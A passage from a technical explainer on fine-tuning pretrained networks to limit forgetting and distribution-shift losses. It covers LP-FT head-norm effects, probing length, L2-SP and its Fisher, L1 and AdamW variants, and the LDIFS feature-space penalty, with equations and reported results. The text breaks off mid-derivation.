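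LP-FT also moved the features less than full fine-tuning did on the four other datasets measured, by factors ranging from about 9 on FMoW to about 1,100 on DomainNet. Target features moved more than shifted ones in nine of ten comparisons, with full fine-tuning on FMoW the exception.

These results agree with the theory in direction, but the difference between target and shifted images is much smaller than in the linear model, where features outside the span of the training data do not move at all. On Living-17, shifted features moved 89% as far as target features during full fine-tuning. The measurements also can't separate the effect of the better head from that of the learning rate, which is usually lower in LP-FT.

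Kumar and colleagues also checked the theory's prediction that early stopping cannot fix full fine-tuning. They chose full fine-tuning's learning rate and stopping point using the shifted test data, an advantage no one would have in practice. They chose the strength of linear probing's penalty in the same way. Average accuracy on the shifted data rose from 59.3% to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and from 66.2% to 67.1% for linear probing.

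The average supports the theory, but the results vary by dataset. On STL, the gap shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, so most of the difference came from the choice of settings. On FMoW, full fine-tuning overtook the probe, 40.2% to 37.1%. On DomainNet, a gap of about 20 points remained.

### The size of the head

Tomihari and Sato identify a second reason why LP-FT moves features less, which is that probing makes the head much larger. They split the change in the network's outputs during fine-tuning into two parts, using the neural tangent kernel approximation:

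change in outputs for x = η Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ

P(x, xᵢ) = (φ(x)·φ(xᵢ) + 1) I

F(x, xᵢ) = V₀ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of x and I is the identity matrix. As before, η is the learning rate, V₀ the starting head, δᵢ the gap between label and prediction, and Θ the kernel of the backbone. P comes from updating the head and F from updating the backbone, so linear probing has only P.

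The head appears twice in F but only once in the formula for feature change. If the head is ten times larger, a backbone update changes the features ten times as much and the outputs a hundred times as much. The same change in the outputs then requires only a tenth as much change in the features.

Linear probing increases the norm of the head's weights because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers. Once the weights point in roughly the right direction, scaling them up raises that confidence. Linear probing trains only the head, so it can't also raise confidence by changing the backbone to separate the classes further, as full fine-tuning can.

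Tomihari and Sato tested this on RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model. On RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the norm of the head was 0.78 both before and after full fine-tuning, but 31 after linear probing. Full fine-tuning moved the features by 21.2 and LP-FT moved them by 3.3. Both used the same learning rate on this dataset, so a lower rate cannot explain the difference.

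They also scaled the head by factors from 0.1 to 100 before fine-tuning. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. This is stronger evidence than the measurements before and after training, because only the head's scale differed between runs. With large heads, LP-FT still generally moved the features less than full fine-tuning did, except on a dataset with only 225 training examples, so the head's direction seems to matter too.

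LP-FT's smaller feature changes brought only modest gains in accuracy. Its target score was higher than full fine-tuning's on five of eight language tasks, lower on two and the same on one. Models trained on Amazon reviews with LP-FT averaged 57.1% accuracy on three shifted sentiment datasets, compared with 56.4% for fully fine-tuned models. That gap is small compared with the variation between runs, and LP-FT was slightly less accurate on one of the three datasets.

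A large head can also make the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by one number chosen on validation data, cut these gaps to 14 and 26 points. It doesn't change accuracy because it keeps the classes in the same order. But scaling does not always work as well. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the average gap after scaling was 9.5 points for LP-FT and 4.5 for full fine-tuning.

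Tomihari and Sato extend the analysis to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a linear backbone, they prove that the F part for LoRA is close to a scaled copy of the F part for full fine-tuning, with probability at least 1 − 4exp(−(ε² − ε³)r/4), where r is the rank of the correction and ε sets the allowed error. This bound can be positive only when r is at least 38, and the experiments used r = 8. The evidence for the claim at practical ranks is therefore empirical. In RoBERTa, the F parts of the two methods had a similar structure.

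Probing first also reduced feature changes with LoRA, from 15.1 to 3.9 on RTE. Yet average accuracy on the three shifted sentiment datasets fell from 58.3% to 54.8%, so smaller feature changes do not guarantee better accuracy on shifted data.

This analysis treats all of fine-tuning as a single gradient step in a linearised network, which is its main limitation. It can explain why a large head reduces feature movement at first, but not where the features end up after long training.

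A large head may also suppress useful changes to the features. In the diagonal linear networks of Anguita and colleagues, a large reset head keeps the features almost fixed, but unlike a probed head, it contains no information about the new task.

### How long to probe

Kumar and colleagues train the probe to convergence, which makes sense if the features are nearly perfect. Ren and colleagues ask how long to train it when some change in the features would help. They call the average gap between labels and predicted probabilities at the start of fine-tuning the "energy" available for changing the features:

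average feature movement ≤ c × average of ‖label − predicted probabilities‖

The bound is loose, and its constant c depends on the network and the training. It suggests that longer probing leaves less energy, which agrees with their result that the features then move less. In the linear model, the length of the feature vectors after fine-tuning rises and then falls as probing gets longer. Ren and colleagues argue that an intermediate amount of probing can be best because it stretches the features in roughly their original directions, which makes the classes easier to separate.

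They tested this on ten combinations of pretraining and target task, comparing no probing, 200 epochs of probing, and the number of probing epochs that gave the best validation accuracy. They did not measure forgetting or accuracy under distribution shift, so the figures below are test accuracy on the target task.

| Pretraining and target task | No probing | 200 epochs | Best length |
|---|---|---|---|
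| ImageNet without labels, flowers | 77.0 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet with labels, flowers | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with labels, flowers | 60.7 | 44.0 | 63.7 |
| ImageNet with labels, STL | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| ImageNet with labels, CIFAR-100 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.0 |

The best probing length did best in all ten combinations, but often by only a few tenths of a point. Some advantage was likely because the search could pick the best of several lengths, including no probing. More informatively, 200 epochs of probing did worse than none in six of the ten cases, so probing to convergence is not a safe default, even for target accuracy.

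The largest loss occurred on flowers with features from CIFAR-10, plausibly because a head fitted to unsuitable features sends the backbone in an unhelpful direction. Too little energy seems a less likely cause, because the probe classified only 7% of the training images correctly after 200 epochs, so large errors remained to drive changes in the backbone. Ren and colleagues treat direction as a separate factor that their measure of energy leaves out.

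They also adjusted the energy without changing the length of probing. One method is label smoothing, which takes, for example, 10% from the correct class's label of 100% and divides it equally among all classes, including the correct one. If the probe trains on smoothed labels and fine-tuning uses the original ones, some error always remains, and it moves the features. On STL, with a backbone pretrained on labelled ImageNet images, smoothing only the probe's labels raised validation accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9%. Smoothing the labels in both stages removed most of the benefit, and smoothing them only during fine-tuning reduced accuracy to 97.0%. The gains are small, but the pattern fits this explanation.

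If a linear head cannot fit the training data, a two-layer head may preserve the features better. On DomainNet sketches, a two-layer head raised the probe's training accuracy from 78% to 95%, reduced how much the features changed, and raised final validation accuracy from 61.5% to 63.8%.

Ren and colleagues recommend starting with a linear head, trying several probing lengths and choosing the one with the best validation accuracy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same advice. This is reasonable when the goal is target accuracy. But validation accuracy on target data doesn't measure how well the model does on shifted data, so the length chosen this way may not be the best one for preserving accuracy under shift.

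### When the task needs a new feature

A probed head is the best available head for the pretrained features, but may not suit the features the network needs after fine-tuning. Boursier and Flammarion formalize this in their two-layer ReLU model, where pretraining has missed one feature and every feature has a weight of 1 in the true output.

Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the features are correlated, and the probe can partly make up for the missing feature by giving the others too much weight. With 20 orthogonal known features, normally distributed inputs and unlimited data, the best weight for each known feature is about 1.045 instead of 1. These weights become wrong as soon as the network starts to learn the missing feature. The head then has to change while the backbone can also change, which LP-FT was meant to avoid.

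Boursier and Flammarion address this by refitting the head throughout fine-tuning. They analyse the limit in which the head learns infinitely faster than the backbone, so it is always optimal for the current features. They also assume that the unit available for the new feature starts with very small weights. Units with smaller weights change direction faster under this kind of training, so in the limit the new unit learns the missing feature before the old ones move at all. The number of examples required grows in proportion to the input dimension and does not depend on how many features the model learned in pretraining.

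The guarantee relies on normally distributed inputs, orthogonal features and pretraining that has recovered the old features exactly. Real training can only approximate an infinitely fast head, for instance with a higher learning rate for the head. Kumar and colleagues tried a rate ten times higher on Living-17, without linear probing first. Accuracy on shifted data was 80.4%, compared with 77.7% for full fine-tuning and 82.6% for LP-FT. Living-17 may not require a feature that pretraining missed, so the experiment does not test the case in which continual refitting should help most.

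## Penalising distance from the pretrained weights: L2-SP

Unlike LP-FT, L2-SP starts from a random head and penalises distance from the pretrained weights. Li and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for weight decay, the penalty most people use for fine-tuning.

### The loss

Weight decay, or the L2 penalty, adds the squared size of the weights to the training loss J:

J(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The gradient of the standard L2 penalty is λw, so every step shrinks each weight by a small fraction. This limits overfitting in a network that starts from random values. But a pretrained network starts from values learned from a large dataset, and shrinking them gradually erases what they encode.

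L2-SP (SP for "starting point") changes where the pull leads. Write w_B for the backbone's weights, w_B⁰ for their pretrained values and w_H for the weights of the new head. The loss becomes

J(w) + (λ/2)‖w_B − w_B⁰‖² + (β/2)‖w_H‖²

The new head has no pretrained values, so the penalty still pulls its weights toward zero. In the 2018 experiments, cross-validation always selected β = 0.01, while the best λ differed between tasks.

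At the first step, the backbone still has its pretrained weights, so the gradient of the penalty on them is zero. This gradient grows in proportion to the weights' distance from their pretrained values. L2-SP therefore does little to limit the first updates caused by a randomly initialised head, but it can pull the weights back later.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, full fine-tuning predicted 0.62 for the unseen input instead of 1. It stopped at the first head and feature entry whose product was 1, although any such pair fits the training example perfectly. If the loss is half the squared error and L2-SP is added with β = 0, training continues along these perfect fits until the feature entry is back at 0.707 and the head is at 1.414. This is the linear-probing solution, and it predicts 1. Decay on the head lowers the prediction. With β = 0.01, it is 0.95 for λ = 1 and 0.81 for λ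 = 0.1. Returning to the pretrained feature does no harm in this example because that feature is perfect.

### A prior centred on the pretrained weights

Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, put both penalties into one probabilistic model. If J is the negative log-probability of the labels, then minimising J plus a squared penalty finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. The two methods differ only in the prior's mean for the backbone:

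weight decay: w_B ~ N(0, I/λ)

L2-SP: w_B ~ N(w_B⁰, I/λ)

These variances assume that J is a sum over the training examples. Training code usually averages instead, which makes the variance 1/(nλ) for n examples. With 10,000 images and λ = 0.01, the prior on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 around its pretrained value. Keeping λ fixed while collecting more data therefore tightens the prior, so it may be worth tuning λ again whenever the dataset grows.

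The identity matrix I treats every weight as equally likely to need changing, and by the same amount. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022) replaces it with a covariance estimated during pretraining, which carries information about the directions in which the pretraining loss is flat, and reports that this consistently beat the identity. Harvey and colleagues tuned both versions and found less consistent results. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the learned covariance reached 83.5% target accuracy and the identity 81.9%. On aircraft models with ten images per class, the figures were 50.9% and 51.3%. They recommend the identity for its simplicity.

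### How far each weight moves

A quadratic approximation shows which weights L2-SP lets go. Take one direction in weight space, and let w⁰ be the pretrained value, w* the value that minimises the task loss and h the curvature of that loss, meaning how steeply it rises on either side of w*. Near the optimum,

J(w) ≈ J(w*) + (h/2)(w − w*)²

Adding (λ/2)(w − w⁰)² and setting the derivative to zero gives

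h(w − w*) + λ(w − w⁰) = 0

w = [h/(h + λ)] w* + [λ/(h + λ)] w⁰

The solution is a weighted average of the new optimum, w*, and the pretrained weight, w⁰. Weight decay pulls the solution towards zero instead, so the w⁰ term disappears. The last two columns below use w⁰ = 2, w* = 3 and λ = 1.

| Curvature h | Share of task optimum | Share of old weight | Final weight, L2-SP | Final weight, weight decay |
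|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.09 | 0.27 |

Where the task loss is steep, both methods end up near the task optimum. Where it is nearly flat, L2-SP keeps the weight close to its old value, while weight decay shrinks it to nearly zero even though the task loss barely depends on it. In a direction that the training data do not constrain, h is zero. Fine-tuning without any penalty leaves such a weight unchanged, as in the linear theory, whereas weight decay eventually shrinks it to zero.

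Weight decay can take a long time to have a noticeable effect. A different group, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), compared a typical weight decay of 0.0001 with none in *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning*. At their default learning rate, target accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on each of seven datasets.

The curvature in the formula comes from the new task. If a direction matters to both the new task and the old one, h is large and the L2-SP penalty has little effect along it, even if the resulting change harms the old task. Li and colleagues also call the assumptions behind the analysis highly simplifying. In a convex problem the starting point makes no difference, but a deep network has many optima, and the one it reaches depends on the path training takes. They cite earlier work by Grachten and Chacón, who used the same penalty but started from random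 weights, and concluded that the result behaved much like training from scratch.

### Why equal distances can have different effects

L2-SP penalises distance from the pretrained weights because this distance is easy to compute. However, it is only a rough guide to what matters to a user, which is whether the network still computes nearly the same function as before fine-tuning.

The effect of moving a weight a given distance depends partly on the curvature of the loss. Moving a weight by 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.02 if the curvature is 4, but by only 0.0005 if the curvature is 0.1. The effect also depends on the head, because a head with large weights magnifies any change in the features.

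Batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range, makes distance between weights an even less reliable measure of how much the model's function has changed. Doubling all the weights just before this step leaves the function unchanged, but L2-SP still penalises the doubling because it moves the weights by a distance equal to the length of the original weight vector. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the penalty can also be small even though the model has become different.

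Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how well weight distance predicts forgetting. They pretrained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone with various methods and settings, and recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing. A curve fitted to the sum of absolute weight changes explained 34% of the variation in forgetting. Weighting the changes by their estimated importance to the old task raised this to 58%. The change in the network's output probabilities on the digits, measured as a KL divergence, explained 96%.

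These figures are evidence against weight distance as a general measure of forgetting, but they don't test L2-SP. Weight distance may predict forgetting poorly across training methods and still work as a penalty within one of them. Output change isn't a dependable substitute either. In language models, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that output change rose with forgetting on one training dataset but often fell as forgetting rose on another, though each correlation is based on only six runs.

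In a more direct test, Tian, Huang and Kira fine-tuned CLIP on the clip-art images in DomainNet, using L2-SP at a range of strengths (*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, 2024). They then tested it on clip art and four other styles of image.

| λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Target accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 79.9 | 41.3 |
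| 0.0001 | 0.53 | 79.8 | 41.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9 | 41.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 69.7 | 37.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3 | 14.9 |

The penalty steadily reduced the distance from the pretrained weights, but reducing it by about 40% did not improve accuracy on shifted data, and reducing it further mainly stopped the model from learning the task. Tian and colleagues attribute this to using the same penalty strength for every layer, and their own method pulls weights toward their pretrained values selectively.

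### Fisher weighting and elastic weight consolidation

The obvious refinement is to hold a weight more firmly if the old task depends on it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this in 2017 with elastic weight consolidation, a method for networks that learn several tasks in sequence. Li and colleagues adapted it to fine-tuning as L2-SP-Fisher, replacing the backbone penalty with

(λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ (wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)²

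Fⱼ is the diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix for weight j. To estimate it, one runs the pretrained network on source images, takes the derivative of each class's log-probability with respect to wⱼ, squares it, and averages over classes (weighted by their predicted probabilities) and images. Fⱼ is large when a small change in wⱼ would noticeably alter the pretrained network's predictions.

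If the weights are treated one at a time, the quadratic result still holds with λFⱼ in place of λ. For h = 4 and λ = 1, a weight with Fⱼ = 16 keeps 80% of its old value instead of 20%. Weights that are important to the old task can therefore stay close to their pretrained values even where the new task's loss strongly favours different ones. But using only the diagonal ignores interactions between weights, and estimating Fⱼ requires access to the source data.

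### The L1 and group-lasso variants

Two other variants are designed to keep some weights exactly at their pretrained values. L1-SP penalises the absolute change, λ Σⱼ |wⱼ − wⱼ⁰|, so the pull towards the pretrained value is equally strong at any distance. In the quadratic approximation, a weight stays at its pretrained value unless h|w* − w⁰| exceeds λ. With the numbers used above, the weight with curvature 4 moves from 2 to 2.75 and the one with curvature 0.1 does not move. Group-Lasso-SP penalises the sum of the lengths, not squared, of the changes to each channel of a convolutional layer, so the weights in a channel tend either to all stay the same or to all change together. Group-Lasso-SP also has a Fisher-weighted version.

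Both penalties did rather poorly. With Places 365 (scene photographs) as the source and Caltech 256 (general objects) as the target, they gave lower accuracy than plain weight decay when there were 60 training images per class. Li and colleagues attribute this to optimisation. The gradient of these penalties jumps at w⁰, where training begins, and stochastic gradient descent works badly with such jumps. An algorithm designed for them also gave substandard results, presumably because it lacks momentum, the running average of past updates that usually speeds up training. Li and colleagues then smoothed out the jumps, but some instability remained. It is therefore unclear from these experiments whether freezing selected weights is a bad idea or just hard to train.

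### The 2018 experiments

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-101, a convolutional network with batch normalisation, on four small datasets. The source dataset was Places 365 for indoor scenes and ImageNet for the rest. They chose λ by cross-validation on the target task and ran the best setting five times. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy on the source task, measured with the original head. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

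| Target dataset | Target accuracy, weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP-Fisher | Source accuracy lost, weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP-Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

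The difference in forgetting is much larger than the difference in target accuracy. The scene network began with 54.7% accuracy on Places 365, and it lost nearly half of that accuracy with weight decay and about a tenth with L2-SP. This retention was a by-product, since λ was chosen only for target accuracy.

Fisher weighting reduced the loss on the source task by another 0.4 to 0.6 points and did not improve target accuracy. Li and colleagues had expected more from it, but good performance on the target task doesn't depend on retaining performance on the source task. They recommend plain L2-SP. Fisher weighting has a small advantage in the table for someone who cares about forgetting, though it requires the source data.

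The gain in target accuracy shrinks with more labelled data, from 2.0 points to 1.1 on Caltech. On Food-101, a much larger dataset, it was 0.4 points. L2-SP also slightly improved pixel-by-pixel labelling of street scenes, raising the usual overlap score from 68.1 to 68.7 with one network and from 72.0 to 73.2 with another.

Li and colleagues also tried freezing the first layers. This considerably improved fine-tuning with weight decay, but no number of frozen layers matched L2-SP with all layers free. L2-SP also seems to have preserved pretrained features when they fine-tuned on dog breeds. For each unit in the network, they calculated how much of the variation in its activations after fine-tuning could be predicted from its activations before. With L2-SP, nearly all of the variation was predictable in the first layers and about 60% in the deepest. With weight decay, even the first layers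 changed substantially.

### Targets that pretraining does not suit

The 2018 targets were favourable to a method that stays close to the pretrained network. Stanford Dogs consists of images taken from ImageNet, and Caltech 256 shares at least 200 categories with it. Li, Chaudhari and colleagues therefore added birds, cars, flowers and aircraft, and gave both penalties the same search over five learning rates and four strengths. Compared with weight decay, L2-SP changed target accuracy by these amounts:

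| Target dataset | Gain from L2-SP (points) |
|---|---|
| Dogs | +2.9 |
| Indoor scenes (from ImageNet) | +1.2 |
| Caltech 256 | +0.5 |
| Cars | +0.5 |
| Flowers | +0.4 |
| Birds | +0.2 |
| Aircraft | −0.3 |

Only the first two gains are large, and even on dogs and Caltech the advantages are smaller than in 2018, when they were 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively.

They also suggest that some of the advantage comes from the learning rate. With batch normalisation, the effective step size is roughly the learning rate divided by the squared size of the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights and so enlarges the steps, while L2-SP keeps both steadier, and small steps work well when the target resembles the source. Step size does matter a great deal on dogs. In separate runs with ordinary weight decay, halving the learning rate and removing momentum cut the error from 17.2% to 10.2%. The rest of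 the explanation is less certain, because the weights they tracked on this dataset grew under weight decay instead of shrinking.

Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, found cases where L2-SP did harm. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained Inception v4 network on four datasets. They also tried applying L2-SP only to the lower layers, with ordinary weight decay on the upper ones. The table gives accuracy on the target datasets.

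| Target dataset | Weight decay | L2-SP on all pretrained layers | L2-SP on lower layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256 | 83.69 | 84.52 | no improvement |
| DTD (textures) | 77.30 | 78.32 | 78.32 |
| Cars | 94.59 | 94.42 | 94.57 |
| Aircraft | 93.78 | 93.29 | 93.86 |

L2-SP on all layers lost 0.2 points on cars and 0.5 on aircraft. Restricting it to the lower layers, which tend to compute more general features, recovered those points but gained almost nothing over weight decay. The search also picked new penalty strengths for the restricted version, so the choice of layers may not account for the whole recovery. The best results on cars and aircraft, 94.86% and 94.50%, used no L2-SP. They came from a lower learning rate in the lower layers and, for aircraft, from starting some of the upper layers from random weights.

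L2-SP can help even when the target is unlike ImageNet. It improved results by a point on textures, which Plested and colleagues chose as their most dissimilar dataset. A better predictor of L2-SP's benefit was whether the pretrained features could already separate the classes. A classifier on frozen features beat a network trained from scratch by 7.8 points on textures but lost by more than 28 on cars and aircraft. This agrees with the quadratic picture, in which anchoring does the most harm when the task optimum lies far from the old weights, but four datasets are few to base a rule on.

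The losses may also have a simpler cause. On cars and aircraft, the best strength for L2-SP on all layers was 0.0001, which barely constrains the backbone. Switching from weight decay to L2-SP also removes the pull towards zero, and that may have hurt these networks more than the pull towards the pretrained weights did.

The amount of data matters at least as much as the kind. With ten aircraft images per class, Harvey and colleagues found that L2-SP raised target accuracy from 40.6% to 51.3%, by far their largest gain. With 50 per class, accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 85.9%. The two experiments in which L2-SP did slightly worse on aircraft used about 67 images per class. The comparison is rough because those experiments used different networks and pretraining, but it suggests that staying close to the pretrained weights helps when training data is scarce, even if those weights suit the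 target task poorly.

With one image per class, L2-SP instead lowered accuracy from 17.3% to 7.0% on pets and from 31.1% to 19.2% on flowers. Tuning probably caused at least part of the drop. Harvey and colleagues chose the settings using a held-out fifth of the images, and with one image per class, every held-out image belongs to a class missing from the training images.

### Cost and use with AdamW

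L2-SP adds less than 1% to the computation of a training step in a ResNet-101 and nothing at inference. It requires a second copy of the backbone's weights in memory. Low-rank adaptation does not need this copy, because the trained correction starts at zero and ordinary weight decay pulls it back toward zero.

The effect of the penalty depends on the optimiser. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, adding the penalty to the loss is equivalent to subtracting ηλ(w − w⁰) from each weight as a separate step, where η is the learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's gradient by √v, a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. When the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its gradient by √v too, as *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) explains for ordinary weight decay. If two weights have drifted equally far, but one has typical gradients of 1 and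 the other of 0.01, the pull on the second is about 100 times as strong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a flaw, since decay should be uniform.

AdamW avoids it by applying the decay outside the division. The equivalent for L2-SP is

w ← w − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλ(w − w⁰)

where m is the running average of the gradient and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Tian and colleagues write L2-SP in this form, except that they measure the distance after the Adam step. Every weight now gives up the same fraction of its drift at each step.

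But this penalty differs from the one in the quadratic analysis. If √v stays roughly constant, a weight settles where its average gradient equals −λ√v(w − w⁰), so the effective strength is λ√v instead of λ. Weights with large gradients on the new task are pulled more strongly toward their pretrained values than in that analysis. With the penalty inside the loss, the weights settle at the point derived above, and Adam changes only how quickly each one gets there. A value of λ that works in one form may be far too strong or too weak in the other, and values from the 2018 experiments, which used stochastic gradient descent, do not carry over to AdamW.

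AdamW's built-in weight decay pulls weights towards zero, so anyone adding L2-SP needs to switch it off for the backbone. If weight decay with strength λ₀ and L2-SP with strength λ are both active, they pull the backbone towards λ/(λ + λ₀) times the pretrained weights. With equal strengths, that is halfway between the pretrained weights and zero. Harvey and colleagues found such a doubled penalty in the code released with *Pre-Train Your Loss* and removed it before running their comparison.

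## Penalising change in internal features: LDIFS

L2-SP measures how far the weights have moved, but they can move far without changing what the network computes. Even without batch normalisation, a hidden ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turns a positive input x into 6x, and so does one with weights of 20 and 0.3. The squared distance between these two pairs of weights is about 331. LDIFS ("ℓ2 distance in feature space") instead penalises changes in the network's internal activations on the fine-tuning images.

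In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) checked how well weight distance tracks changes in a network's outputs. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from random weights and measured how far its weights and outputs moved. A weight change of a given size usually altered the outputs more early in training than later. Between successive epochs, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training. Distance from the starting weights, which is closest to what L2-SP penalises, did increase with output change, although the relationship shifted over time. The paper also reports that a few hundred images are enough to estimate the output distance to within a few percent, so penalising such a distance directly is practical.

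### Weight and feature distances during fine-tuning

Mukhoti and colleagues arrived at LDIFS by investigating why L2-SP forgot less than the other methods they tested. They fine-tuned CLIP with six methods and tracked the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The weights kept moving away under the four methods without a weight penalty, including LP-FT. Under the two versions of L2-SP, which differed only in how the head was initialised, the weights moved away slightly and then came back.

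Features behaved similarly. During training on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, the features of the L2-SP networks first moved away from the pretrained ones and then partly returned, while those of the other networks stayed far away. The pattern was the same when measured on EuroSAT's training and test images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. The methods that changed the features most also forgot more.

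Comparing only these six methods doesn't show whether weight distance or feature distance matters more for forgetting, because L2-SP kept both small. On EuroSAT, LDIFS ended further from the pretrained weights than L2-SP but closer to the pretrained features, and it forgot less. This is better evidence than the original correlation that feature distance matters more, though it comes from one network and one fine-tuning dataset.

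### The loss and the feature vector

LDIFS adds one term to the usual classification loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ; w_B) − Φ(xᵢ; w_B⁰)‖²

Here xᵢ is one of the N fine-tuning images, and w_B and w_B⁰ are the current and pretrained weights of the backbone, as before. Φ is a vector of activations from several depths of the network. The penalty does not apply to the head, which can start from a linear probe or from CLIP's zero-shot head.

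For CLIP's ViT-B/32 image network, Mukhoti and colleagues build Φ from all the network's tokens at five evenly spaced depths. The network cuts a 224 × 224 image into 49 squares, each 32 pixels wide, and turns each square into a token. It adds one more token that gathers information about the whole image. Each of the 50 tokens is a list of 768 numbers, which the network updates layer by layer. At each of the five depths, LDIFS flattens the tokens into a vector of 50 × 768 = 38,400 numbers and scales that vector to unit length. It then joins the five vectors into one vector of 192,000 numbers.

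Dividing by the length gives each depth the same total weight in the penalty and means that only the direction of each vector counts. If θ is the angle between the old and new vectors at one depth, that depth contributes 2(1 − cos θ). With an angle of about 8 degrees at every depth, cos θ is 0.99 and the five depths add up to 0.1. At λ = 10, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is then 1. A classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3, so even modest rotations add a substantial penalty at this λ.

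LDIFS does not penalise multiplying all the activations at one depth by the same number. It can penalise other changes that leave the network's function intact, such as swapping two units in a recorded layer, so it constrains more than the input-output function.

The idea of combining features from several depths comes from LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look to people, introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). LDIFS compares the features of the same image in two networks, rather than those of two images in one frozen network. LPIPS also rescales the activations at each image position separately, so every position is on the same scale. LDIFS rescales all the activations at a given depth together, so tokens with large activations influence the penalty more.

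### One training step

Before training, LDIFS makes a copy of the pretrained backbone and freezes it. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images (128 in the experiments).
2. Pass them through the network being trained. Record the activations at the five depths and compute the cross-entropy from the head's predictions.
3. Pass exactly the same images, including any random crops or flips, through the frozen copy and record the same five depths.
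4. Normalise both sets of activations, compute the squared distance for each image, average over the batch and multiply by λ.
5. Add the penalty to the cross-entropy and update the head and backbone by gradient descent. The frozen copy stays as it was.

As with L2-SP, the penalty has no effect at the first step, which is one reason to combine LDIFS with linear probing.

The main overhead of LDIFS is an extra forward pass through the frozen copy of the pretrained model at each training step. Computing gradients takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so an ordinary step takes about as long as three forward passes and an LDIFS step about as long as four. This is around a third more computation, far more than L2-SP adds. For ViT-B/32, the frozen copy has about 88 million weights and takes up around 350 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Its recorded activations add 98 megabytes for a batch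 of 128, and its other activations can be discarded because it needs no gradients. Mukhoti and colleagues ran each experiment on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. The finished model is no larger or slower than one from ordinary fine-tuning.

Computing the old features once and storing them would avoid the extra pass, but the features take 768 kilobytes per image, or 15 gigabytes for EuroSAT's 19,600 training images and about a terabyte for ImageNet. Stored features would also be wrong for any image that is randomly cropped or flipped during training. LDIFS uses features from five depths rather than every layer, also to limit memory.

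### Other datasets and earlier layers

LDIFS uses only the fine-tuning images, but after training on EuroSAT, features also stayed close to the pretrained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that images from the fine-tuning task can be enough, without an outside dataset. This is encouraging because satellite photographs look little like cars, animals or road signs. A plausible reason is that all images pass through the same weights, so limiting how much the features change for one kind of image also limits how much they can change for others.

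*Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) also uses the pretrained CLIP model as the anchor, but compares old and new outputs on a public image dataset separate from the fine-tuning data. The dataset is chosen to cover a wide range of subjects, though CLIP's own pretraining data would be ideal. A broad reference set covers more of what CLIP learned in pretraining, but each training step has to process additional images.

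Mukhoti and colleagues used an ablation on EuroSAT to test whether the earlier layers matter. When they penalised only the last layer's features, probe accuracy on other datasets was much lower than when they penalised features at all five depths, and the distance between the full feature vectors remained large. Fine-tuning had evidently kept the final features similar on satellite images while changing the layers that produce them, and those changes could then affect the final features of other images.

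Part of the gap may come from λ rather than the choice of layers. With normalised features, each depth can add at most 4 to the squared distance, so five depths can add up to 20. If λ stayed at 10 for the last-layer version, as in the paper's other results, the total penalty was probably much weaker than in the five-depth version. Tuning λ separately for each version would show how much the earlier layers themselves contribute.

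### How the feature penalty relates to L2-SP

For small weight changes, a penalty on features is a penalty on weights that charges different amounts for different directions. Write δ = w_B − w_B⁰ for the change in the backbone's weights. Let Jᵢ now stand for the Jacobian of the features of image i (not the loss, as in the discussion of L2-SP). This is a table with one row per feature and one column per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which that feature changes with that weight. To first order,

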